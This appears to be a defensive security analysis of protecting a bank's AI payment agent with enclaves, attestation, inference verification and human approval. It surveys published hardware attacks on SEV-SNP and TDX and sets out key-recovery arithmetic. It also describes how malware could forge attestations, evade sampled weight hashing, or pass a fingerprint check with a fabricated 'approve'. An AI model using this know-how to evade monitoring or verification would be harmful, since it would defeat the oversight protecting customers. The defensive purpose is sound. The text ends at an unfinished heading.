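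Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) showed in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* that a malicious SGX enclave could take over the program that loaded it. An SGX enclave shares an address space with that program and can read and write its memory, but the program can't look inside the enclave, so malware can hide there. The malicious enclave searched the program for useful fragments of code and chained them together to run arbitrary commands.

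A confidential virtual machine has no comparable access to its host's memory, so this attack doesn't apply to the payment agent. Malware inside the agent's virtual machine would be hidden but largely confined there, and would mainly threaten the agent's own decisions.

An enclave can also lead people to trust a bad decision more than they should. Martinez writes for the Confidential Computing Consortium, in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, that attestation "doesn't just claim security, it proves it". A bank officer who sees "verified" beside an approval may check the invoice less carefully. The proof-of-guardrail paper warns against a similar misreading. The bank could instead label the approval "produced by the approved program", which is all the attestation shows.

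The first remedy for hidden malware is a small image whose contents people can inspect. The consortium recommends making as much of the trusted computing base open source as possible. In its UK response, it also points to Confidential Containers, an open-source project with a virtual machine image that runs only prescribed programs. That restriction would stop malware that unpacks and starts a new program. It would be much less effective against malicious Python code, because Python has to be one of the prescribed programs. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite a case in which an add-on for a chat program hid its code under 64 layers of encoding and ran it in memory without saving it to disk.

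The bank can also move its monitoring inside the enclave. A small logging program in the image could send every prompt, tool call and newly loaded library to the bank's own computers. Malware that gains control of the virtual machine could falsify later entries, but it couldn't delete those the logger had already sent. The logger adds to the trusted computing base, and its logs contain customer data that the bank has to protect.

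Records of approved measurements help only after someone has identified a malicious package. If the bank keeps a list of packages for each m, it can then find every image that contains lightning 2.6.2, withdraw approval for those images and replace any keys they received.

The loss of outside scanning seems tolerable for a bank that builds its own image. Malware with kernel rights can deceive a scanner on an ordinary server anyway, and the bank can make up for much of the loss with checks before launch and logs from inside the enclave. A customer who rents an agent in someone else's closed enclave can do neither, so the loss of scanning is a much stronger objection in that case.

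### The consortium's case for enclaves

Bursell (2026), in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, bases the consortium's case on who controls the machine. A system administrator probably lacks the authority of the company's finance chief, but on an ordinary server the administrator can read or change the finance chief's agent and steal the key it uses to authorise payments. An enclave protects the agent's identity, keys, data and "mission" from anyone who controls the infrastructure.

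This argument is sound as long as the hardware is not compromised, and it applies equally to malware with an administrator's rights. But the enclave only prevents them from rewriting the agent's instructions. A fraudster can still try to redirect the agent through an invoice it reads.

Narayan and colleagues give another good reason to use enclaves. They point out that software that filters poisoned notes or checks an agent's planned actions becomes irrelevant if an attacker can alter the memory or weights underneath it. An enclave can keep the host from switching off these defences against prompt injection and poisoned notes.

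Running tool servers in attested enclaves exposes impostor servers, if the agent refuses to use any server it can't verify, and stops the host from altering genuine ones. It doesn't protect the agent from a tool whose own developer wrote a misleading description, and Forough and colleagues warn that an attested tool can still return harmful instructions. The consortium is therefore only partly right to claim, in its US submission, that this setup eliminates impostor servers and prevents attackers from poisoning tools.

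Attestation can show that the approved program started on genuine hardware, but even repeated attestation can't show that nobody has broken into the program since. Martinez therefore overstates what attestation can do by presenting it as the way a company can know that its AI's environment hasn't been compromised.

The Confidential Computing Consortium is more careful in *Securing the Agentic Future*, which lists memory poisoning among the main risks but claims only that enclaves address "several" of them. The consortium's UK response concedes that isolation does not address poisoned logic or the manipulation of an agent's memory. It calls for additional monitoring and limits on how many requests an agent accepts, and advises operators to treat agents as untrusted. For the bank, a valid attestation should therefore never raise the amount the gate lets the agent pay.

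## How have enclaves themselves been broken?

An enclave protects the payment agent only if its hardware and firmware work as designed, and researchers have found many cases in which they don't. Attacks by software on the host have repeatedly broken AMD's SEV-SNP since 2023, and AMD has released patches for most of the flaws. Attacks using cheap devices on the memory bus have broken both Intel's and AMD's designs, and neither company planned to patch the ones that appeared in 2025. All these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, but several teams have published their code.

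The bank is mainly worried about malware, so the first question is what access an attack needs. Most of the software attacks need control of the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) shows how an intruder might get close to that control. Researchers with a virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 GB of the host server's memory. Reading a host's memory can reveal passwords and keys that lead to control of the host, though it does not give that control by itself.

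### From a stolen key to a forged approval

Foreshadow, a 2018 attack on Intel's SGX, could steal the key that a machine uses to prove its enclaves are genuine. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before checking whether the program has permission for them. If it doesn't, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Foreshadow used these traces to read the contents of enclaves, including the one that holds this attestation key. With the key, an attacker could make software running outside an enclave appear to be running inside one. Intel responded with new microcode (low-level code that controls the processor) and new keys for updated machines.

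Foreshadow could only read data, but a stolen attestation key also defeats integrity. Suppose malware controls the payment agent's host and its author has such a key:

1. The malware starts an altered copy of the agent outside any enclave.
2. The bank's payment software sends its challenge c. The malware writes an attestation document containing c, the approved measurement m and a public key of its own, and signs the document with the stolen key.
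3. The signature is valid and m is correct, so the key service encrypts the agent's signing key for the malware.
4. The malware approves a fraudulent request that the real agent would have refused, and the action gate pays.

The attacker never touches the real agent's memory, and the real agent doesn't need to be running. The hash d, which ties an answer to its question, doesn't help because the malware can compute it too. The stolen key can also come from a different machine. A criminal could buy a server of the right type, extract its key at home with a physical attack, and build the key into malware that runs on other machines. The bank can prevent this by accepting attestations only from particular machines.

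A direct attack on enclave memory begins after the genuine agent has started, passed attestation and received its signing key. The attacker then changes the agent's 30-day rule to 3 days. To do this, the malware must run on the same server as the agent and exploit a flaw in that server's processor.

### Undone writes and a shifted stack

CacheWarp was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk. A processor keeps recent writes in its cache before sending them to memory. *CacheWarp* (2024) describes how a hostile hypervisor can use an instruction that discards cached data to erase some of a virtual machine's writes while others reach memory. The program then continues with old values. If the agent's code set a variable to 0 and changed it to 1 for a flagged account, undoing the second write would remove the flag. AMD released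 microcode for its Zen 3 processors and fixed the flaw in Zen 4.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) attacked the stack pointer, the number a program uses to find its current working data in memory. That data includes the place to continue from after each subroutine. With hyperthreading, each processor core runs two programs at once, and the two share some of the core's settings. By flipping an undocumented setting at the right moment, a hypervisor on one half of the core could shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other half by up to 640 bytes. The program might then return to the wrong place or use the wrong value as a subroutine's result. The hypervisor can get the timing right because, as Asad and colleagues explain, it can pause and resume a virtual machine at will.

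The researchers needed no code inside the virtual machine and couldn't read its memory. They still logged in without a password, gained administrator rights, ran their own code in the kernel and recovered a private RSA key from one faulty signature.

The RSA attack shows how a small loss of integrity can reveal a secret. An RSA public key contains an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, signing software often computes a signature s in two halves, one for each prime, and combines them. If h is the number to be signed, a correct s makes s^e − h a multiple of both primes. If a fault spoils only the half for q, the result is still a multiple of p but not of q, so

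p = gcd(s^e − h, N)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For example, let p = 5, q = 11, N = 55, e = 3 and h = 7. The correct signature is 28, but a fault in the half for 11 could change it to 18. Then 18³ − 7 = 5,825, and the greatest common divisor of 5,825 and 55 is 5. One bad signature has revealed a secret prime, and the private key follows from it. If the payment agent signed its orders this way, its software should check every signature before releasing it.

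AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the StackWarp flaw at 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one common scale and 4.6 on its successor. Both scales lower the score when an attack requires administrator rights. That makes sense for ordinary software, but an enclave is supposed to withstand attackers who have those rights. The bank therefore shouldn't use such scores to decide which patches are urgent.

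### Attacks on AMD's security processor

SEV-SNP depends on the reverse map table, which records the owner of each memory page, and the AMD Secure Processor has to fill it in when the server starts. Schlüter and Shinde found that a single write to the table at that stage was enough to break SEV-SNP on Zen 3, 4 and 5. AMD issued fixes for this attack, RMPocalypse, in October 2025.

Researchers at ETH Zurich then attacked the network inside the chip that connects the Secure Processor to memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) rerouted its traffic so that start-up appeared to succeed without the protections in place. The attacker could then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. The attack requires control of the boot firmware (BIOS), and Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the addresses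 of devices inside the chip to make the Secure Processor write values the attacker chose.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) required only control of the hypervisor. The researchers changed a setting so that the Secure Processor bypassed the main cores' caches. It then read outdated values from memory, and old data from the caches could later overwrite what it wrote. They used this to forge the record of a virtual machine's security policy and switch on debug mode, which gave the hypervisor full access to the machine's memory. The attack worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors they tested. They informed AMD in September 2025, and AMD accepted that the flaw was one SEV-SNP should prevent.

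The latest attack in this series, *Mior* (2026), became public in November 2026. It sends the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the Secure Processor reads values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was never filled in. The researchers could then read and write a virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, whose attestations then described the harmless program.

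Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS as well as the device. On a server like the bank's, which has eight GPUs, malware that has reached the BIOS would probably have a suitable device to use. The researchers ran the attack on one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable.

Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA, because neither relies on a separate security processor in this way. Of the two designs that cloud customers can most easily rent, TDX therefore has the better recent record against malware on the host. This may be partly because one research group has concentrated on AMD's internal network. Unmitigated Risk also lists two attacks on TDX from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler.

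### Leaks through side channels

A side channel reveals protected data through timing, power consumption or another trace. *SKYFALL*, also published in November 2026, exploits how AMD processors search their cache. A processor computes a short hash of an address to guess where the data is in the cache. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose an address of their own whose hash matches that of a protected address and sample the data stored at the protected address.

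When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from it. For the test, they changed the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead step through the machine's instructions until the key appeared there.

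*Heracles* (2025) shows how to extract secrets from the encrypted memory itself. The hypervisor can move a virtual machine's encrypted pages, and the processor re-encrypts them at the new address. The same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, so an attacker can compare ciphertexts to work out what a page contains. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD has released mitigations.

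AMD treats many other side channels as known limits of the design. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for measuring leaks from SEV-SNP machines, places all the toolkit's techniques in an already known category. AMD likewise describes PowerHooK, which recovers parts of encryption keys from the processor's power readings, as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

For the payment agent, side channels matter mainly when they reveal a key. Zhang and colleagues point out that programs inside the virtual machine can protect themselves against the common kinds of leak. The bank's signing code should take the same time and access the same memory addresses whatever the key is. This would not stop Skyfall, which reads the registers directly, so the bank also needs AMD's patch.

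### A stolen seed that outlives the patches

A verifier can refuse machines with outdated firmware only if old firmware can't pretend to be new. AMD prevents this with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and the seed for each firmware version v comes from the seed of the version above it:

seed(v − 1) = Hash(seed(v))

Firmware version 5 receives seed(5), from which it can compute seed(4) but not seed(6), because nobody can reverse the hash. The attestation key depends on the seed, so malware that loads a flawed version 5 can sign only as version 5 or lower, and a verifier that requires version 6 will reject the signature.

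In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of server processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They first had to run their own code on the Secure Processor. Milan's built-in start-up code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but not on the decrypted result. Decrypting correctly signed firmware with a wrong key produces different instructions, and it takes a few minutes to find a key that produces an instruction that jumps to the attacker's program.

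This step gives the attacker only the seed of a very old version. Shen and Qin reached the root seed by exploiting the fuses that store it, which are one-way switches inside the chip. Software can't read these fuses after start-up, but it can still set them. Setting a fuse changes every key derived from the seed, unless that fuse was already set. An attacker can therefore work out all 256 bits by setting one fuse at a time and restarting the machine. They can then forge an attestation for any firmware version, even one that AMD has not released.

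The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, for instance through the management controller. AMD can't change the start-up code in chips it has already sold. The newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack. Requiring a newer firmware version doesn't protect Milan, because the attacker can forge the version number. The bank should refuse Milan processors for the payment agent, even though this is inconvenient for cloud companies that still rent them out.

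| Attack on SEV-SNP | Published | What the attacker must control | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | Hypervisor | Undoes memory writes | Microcode for Zen 3, fixed in Zen 4 |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Hypervisor | Breaks page ownership | AMD fixes |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Redirects programs, reveals keys | Microcode from July 2025 |
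| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Changes memory, forges attestations | AMD fix |
| Root seed theft | May 2026 | Host and its firmware | Forges any firmware version | Start-up code can't change |
| Staleus | August 2026 | Hypervisor | Changes memory | AMD advisory |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Changes memory, forges attestations | Firmware from August, more due in December |
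| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | Reveals registers and keys | Microcode from August, more firmware in November |

### Devices on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its socket. WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, used interposers to attack servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap recorded encrypted data and matched repeated ciphertexts to known contents, which was enough to steal SGX attestation keys. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Battering RAM's board cost less than $50 and could also interfere with the memory. It made two addresses lead to the same location, but only after the server had finished its start-up checks for such overlaps, and this let an attacker copy or replace an enclave's encrypted data.

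Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to intercept. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded its traffic with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. They also took signing keys from a virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor, which was possible because AMD's ciphertext hiding works only against the hypervisor.

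One recorded signature was enough to reveal Intel's key. To sign a number h with a private key x, the processor picks a secret random number k and publishes two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × x) / k

The calculation takes place modulo a public prime n, which means that only the remainder after division by n counts. The processor computes r from k in small steps, and in each step it copies an entry from a table to a fixed place in memory. Each entry has its own ciphertext there, so an observer can tell which entry the processor used and piece k together. Then

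x = (s × k − h) / r

For example, if n = 23, h = 5, r = 3, k = 4 and s = 18, then s × k − h is 67, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by n. Dividing 21 by r gives x = 7. Real keys are far too large to guess, but the calculation is just as simple once k is known.

TEE.fail also undermines GPU attestation, because that depends on the protected virtual machine on the CPU, the researchers said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could fake that virtual machine and present a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model application with no protection. An attacker could do the same with a payment agent whose weights they had edited.

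*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further by altering what DDR5 memory stores. The researchers' $159 board makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old data remains and still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they dropped the writes that should have emptied a new page table. The table kept entries they had prepared, which gave their own virtual machine access to any location in memory.

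DDRop used this access to switch on another virtual machine's debug mode. The attacker couldn't choose the encrypted setting directly, but each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. The attacker then copied the machine's memory and restored the original settings, leaving its attestation unchanged. DDRop could also overwrite the measurement of a virtual machine the attacker had launched, so that a program with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. Intel had recommended its "cryptographic integrity" mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode prevented DDRop from switching on debug mode in other virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine.

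| Attack | Device cost | Memory | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

### The dispute over physical access

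In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same reason for leaving another attack unpatched. In its own response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists three recent generations of its server processors as affected and repeats its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

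A patch may not be possible. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, microcode can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The Hacker News quotes the Battering RAM researchers, who say a real defence would require a fundamental redesign.

The researchers object that many people use enclaves because they don't trust whoever has the machine. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server that passes attestation, wherever it is. A user of such a network can't tell whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in the home of someone who could physically tamper with it. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that insiders, tampering during delivery and government orders could all give an attacker access to a guarded server. Their board takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

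The dispute also affects AI services for the public. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question technology companies' claim that enclaves are the solution when AI features in messaging apps need a company's servers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from large and small companies that use enclaves.

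Intel and AMD disclose this limit in their technical documents, and it is reasonable to sell a product that stops only software attacks. But the limit is easy to miss when enclaves are said, as they often are, to protect data even from the cloud company. The researchers' objection is right for blockchain networks and for services that ask the public to trust the operator's hardware, but weaker for a bank that has a contract with an established cloud company and mainly fears malware.

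The bank still has to consider physical attacks, because an attacker may be able to use a key stolen from any machine against it. Intel advises customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that owners can prove which platforms they control by identifying their certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are starting to check a machine's location or accept only processors on an approved list. The bank could ask its cloud company to identify the company's processors and have the payment software reject all others. The software would then reject a document forged with a key from a criminal's own server, whatever measurement the document contained.

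### Patches and the malware threat

Zhang and colleagues told AMD about StackWarp on 24 March 2025. AMD released a microcode fix 112 days later, on 14 July, and the researchers published the attack in January 2026. But the firmware package for server makers using AMD's popular 9004 series didn't appear until 15 December 2025, and they then had to turn it into an update for each model. Until a patch arrives, a cloud company can prevent StackWarp by switching off hyperthreading, which reduces performance somewhat.

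AMD's first firmware fix for Mior dates from August 2026, but according to The Hacker News, AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, after the attack had become public. A bank that rents a server can't install any of these updates itself, so it can only refuse to use the machine until the cloud company has installed them.

AMD's attestation makes this refusal practical because it includes the firmware and microcode version numbers. For StackWarp, AMD publishes the lowest safe microcode version for each processor type. On one version of the 9005 series, the number must be at least 51 in hexadecimal, so the bank's payment software should reject a machine that reports 4F. The key service should apply the same rule, or an unpatched machine could still obtain the signing key.

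A version check should help even against Mior, because the researchers forged the measurement m but didn't replace the Secure Processor's firmware, which supplies the version number. It doesn't help against a key stolen from a fully updated machine, as in TEE.fail, or against a stolen Milan root seed. Only a list of approved processors that excludes all Milan chips protects against both.

The bank has to set the minimum versions itself. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, vulnerable SGX machines kept their "trusted" status for months after the flaws became public. A strict rule can stop the payment agent for days whenever AMD publishes a new minimum, so the bank's fallback must be able to last that long.

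No version check can detect a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Academic teams published at least five software attacks on SEV-SNP between October 2025 and November 2026, so a well-funded attacker could plausibly find another and keep it secret. Ordinary criminals would find this much harder. Malware with hypervisor rights needs no further flaw to tamper with an unprotected server, but to tamper with a patched enclave it needs an unknown flaw in the processor or its firmware. Some of the published attacks also required control of the BIOS. An enclave with current patches is therefore a strong defence against common malware, but the bank shouldn't count on it to stop a state's intelligence service.

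If an attacker steals a key, the damage depends on how long the key remains valid. The bank can replace the agent's signing key every day and require a new attestation each time, so a stolen key soon stops working. Attestation keys last much longer. A chipmaker can revoke one after learning of a theft, but the theft may go undetected if the thief uses the key sparingly.

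## What else can protect the reasoning, alone or together with an enclave?

Even a patched enclave leaves the bank exposed to unknown processor flaws, stolen attestation keys and bit flips in GPU memory. Other methods can cover some of these gaps, and a few could replace the enclave. They range from locking down an ordinary server, which doesn't slow the model, to proving every step of the model's arithmetic, which takes dozens of times as long as running the model.

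### A dedicated machine with verified start-up

The bank could buy a server, keep it in its own building and run only the payment agent on it. That removes the cloud company, its hypervisor and its staff from the trusted computing base. With Secure Boot, the standard system for verified start-up on servers, each piece of software checks the signature on the next piece before running it, so the firmware checks the boot loader and the boot loader checks the kernel.

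The server can also record what it loaded. Its Trusted Platform Module has a register R that software can't set directly. Software can only extend it with the hash of each new component:

R_new = Hash(R_old ‖ Hash(component))

If malware replaces the boot loader, R has a different value, and the malware can't find another component that would restore the expected value. A monitoring service on another computer can compare R with a reference value and raise an alarm if the two differ.

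The weak point is the management controller. NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws in controller firmware that many server makers use (*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*). One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. The team used the controller to change the host's stored settings and switch off Secure Boot. American Megatrends, which makes the firmware, patched the flaws. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, another controller firmware, that let attackers bypass the login or gain higher privileges. NVIDIA recommends putting controllers on a separate network and logging every change to their firmware and settings.

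Verified start-up can't stop an intruder who exploits a kernel flaw once the server is running, and that intruder can then rewrite the agent's memory. A dedicated machine therefore protects against malware less well than an enclave does, though it protects better against a bribed technician at a cloud company. The bank can get both protections by running the enclave on its own server.

### Hashing the weights while the model runs

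The bank could also repeatedly hash the weights in GPU memory. A full pass takes minutes, long enough for an attacker to edit the weights and restore them, but hashing random samples of the weights is harder to evade.

Suppose a program divides the weights into 400,000 blocks of 1 MB and hashes 1,000 random blocks every two seconds. A rank-one edit to a matrix of 67 million 16-bit weights changes about 134 blocks. The probability that one check includes at least one of them is

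1 − (1 − 134/400,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.28

The program will almost certainly find an edit that stays in place for a minute, but about half the time it will miss one that lasts only four seconds, which the attacker makes around a single decision.

A flipped bit changes only one block, so each check has a 0.25% chance of finding it. Freivalds' test suits this case better because it checks the results of the arithmetic.

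Malware in the kernel can falsify the hashes, so the checking program should run inside the enclave. It can then detect bit flips and some malicious libraries, but not changes to the system prompt or the cached context.

### Why the same model gives different answers on different GPUs

Another approach is to repeat the decision on a second server and compare the results. An attacker would then have to control both machines. But two machines often produce different text even when neither has been tampered with.

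Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU and on how many requests it is processing together. Different generations of NVIDIA GPUs also round differently inside their fastest arithmetic units, the tensor cores.

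*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab) explains that a model's answers to the same input can vary even when the program always picks the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same input produced 80 different answers.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and test, 31 to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. The differences begin where the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. The gap between their scores was less than 0.1 in about 1% of positions, and changing the type of GPU typically shifted that gap by 0.063.

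These figures give a rough estimate for the payment agent. A gap smaller than 0.063 occurs in about 0.6% of positions, and only half of the shifts go in the direction that changes the winner, so each token has about a 0.3% chance of changing. For 500 tokens of reasoning, the probability of at least one change is

1 − 0.997^500 ≈ 0.78

Most of these changes are harmless. In the earlier example, "refuse" scored 4 and "approve" scored 2, a gap about thirty times the typical shift. But one changed word early in the reasoning can change what follows, and in a doubtful case the model may reach the opposite decision.

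Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the sums. Thinking Machines Lab's method makes results repeatable on one type of GPU but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to Cooper and colleagues. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the inference programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. It also describes a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed order of sums and goes back if a token differs. *EigenAI* (2026) requires both machines to use the same type of GPU.

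Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, a system that keeps the order the same across GPU types. It gave identical text in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test, and differed on a single problem in the twelfth. It runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method, but it can't use tensor cores for the model's main multiplications. The researchers tested it on single GPUs, so it is less certain to work as well for a large model spread over eight.

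### Checks that tolerate small differences

The second server can read the first server's text and check whether the model would have produced it, instead of writing its own answer. This takes less server time, because a model often reads text three to five times as fast as it writes it.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced TOPLOC, which makes a compact fingerprint from the largest intermediate values in the model's last layer. A verifier with the same weights recomputes those values and accepts small differences. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work by computers that its developers didn't control. Verification was up to 100 times faster than generation. The developers could also check random samples, because cheaters risked a penalty.

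This is a poor fit for the bank. Penalties don't deter malware, and it may need only one fraudulent payment. If the bank checked a tenth of its decisions, that payment would escape detection nine times out of ten. Karvonen and colleagues identify a more basic weakness. A fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Malware could write "release payment", run those words through the genuine model, and submit a valid fingerprint.

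Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. The inference program adds a random number g_i, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score z_i and picks the token with the largest total. This gives the same probabilities as an ordinary random draw. Both servers derive the random numbers from the same seed, so they should nearly always pick the same token. If the first server reports token t but the second would have picked token u, the difference is

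δ = (z_u + T × g_u) − (z_t + T × g_t)

If the totals are 4.5 for "refuse" and 2.3 for "approve", and malware reports "approve", then δ is 2.2, far more than rounding normally causes. The bank has to choose the seed itself, which also stops malware from controlling the random numbers.

In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. But Karvonen and colleagues designed it mainly to find persistent faults, and their standard score averages over many tokens. If malware changed one token in 300, and that token had a δ of 2.2, the average would rise by only 0.007, so the bank should also set a limit on the largest single difference. Where "approve" and "refuse" are almost tied, no limit can separate tampering from rounding, so those cases should go to an officer.

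Checking every large transfer this way requires a second server with the same weights, though one server could check several agents. As long as the second server gets the request and the system prompt directly from the bank, the check catches tampering with the first server's weights, cached context or output, but not a backdoor that both copies of the weights share.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

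A cryptographic proof lets the bank check the model's computation without trusting the server's hardware or relying on an attestation key that could be stolen. The bank first fixes the weights with a commitment, a short value that works like a hash. The server then runs the model and produces a proof that these weights, this prompt and this random seed lead to this answer. The proof system turns the computation into a huge set of equations and tests random combinations of them, so a false answer has a negligible chance of passing. Malware that edits the weights, the cached context or the answer can't produce a valid proof, even with full control of the server.

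In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. FlashProve, which a team led by Anthropic released in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

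| Method | Model | Cost compared with running the model normally |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with eight GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 3 to 14% less output |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the time |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU cost |

A factor of 50 would make a chatbot impractical, but it matters much less for a few large transfers a day. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The bank could hold a four-million-euro payment for the two minutes it takes to make and check the proof.

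The proofs also require exact whole-number arithmetic, so the bank has to run a modified version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Modified versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. The bank would be limited to models that the proof systems support, and the best of those may be worse at judging invoices than the strongest closed models.

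Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choices, while FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. With this default, malware could write false reasoning in favour of a transfer and obtain a valid proof that the real model would continue with "approve". FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

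Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists attackers who tamper with a model's output among the threats that provable inference addresses. The team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, and people still have to audit the code that produces the proofs.

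Some proofs take less computing because they check only samples of the model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples the model's ordinary arithmetic, so it doesn't need a whole-number version of the model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. Song states that the system is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, not those who do the full computation and then make small changes to the output. It can therefore miss a change from "refuse" to "release payment".

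### An officer's approval

The bank can also require an officer to approve the largest transfers by signing with a key on a separate device. The action gate blocks any such transfer without that signature. This protects against malware on the agent's server and, unlike a proof or a second copy of the model, can also stop a payment when deceptive input has caused the model to make a wrong decision.

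If officers stopped nine in ten of the fraudulent payments that the agent approves, the average loss in the earlier example would fall from four million euros a year to 400,000. Checking 15 large transfers a day, at 20 minutes each, would take an officer five hours.

Officers are much less useful if they only confirm what the agent wrote. Malware that controls the agent can produce a convincing explanation, and an officer who has seen a hundred correct approvals may stop reading them. The officer should therefore get the request from the bank's own system and reach a view before seeing the agent's answer. A forged invoice can deceive both the officer and the model, so for a new recipient the officer can phone the customer on the number already in the bank's records, which the invoice can't change.

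### Three enclaves that vote

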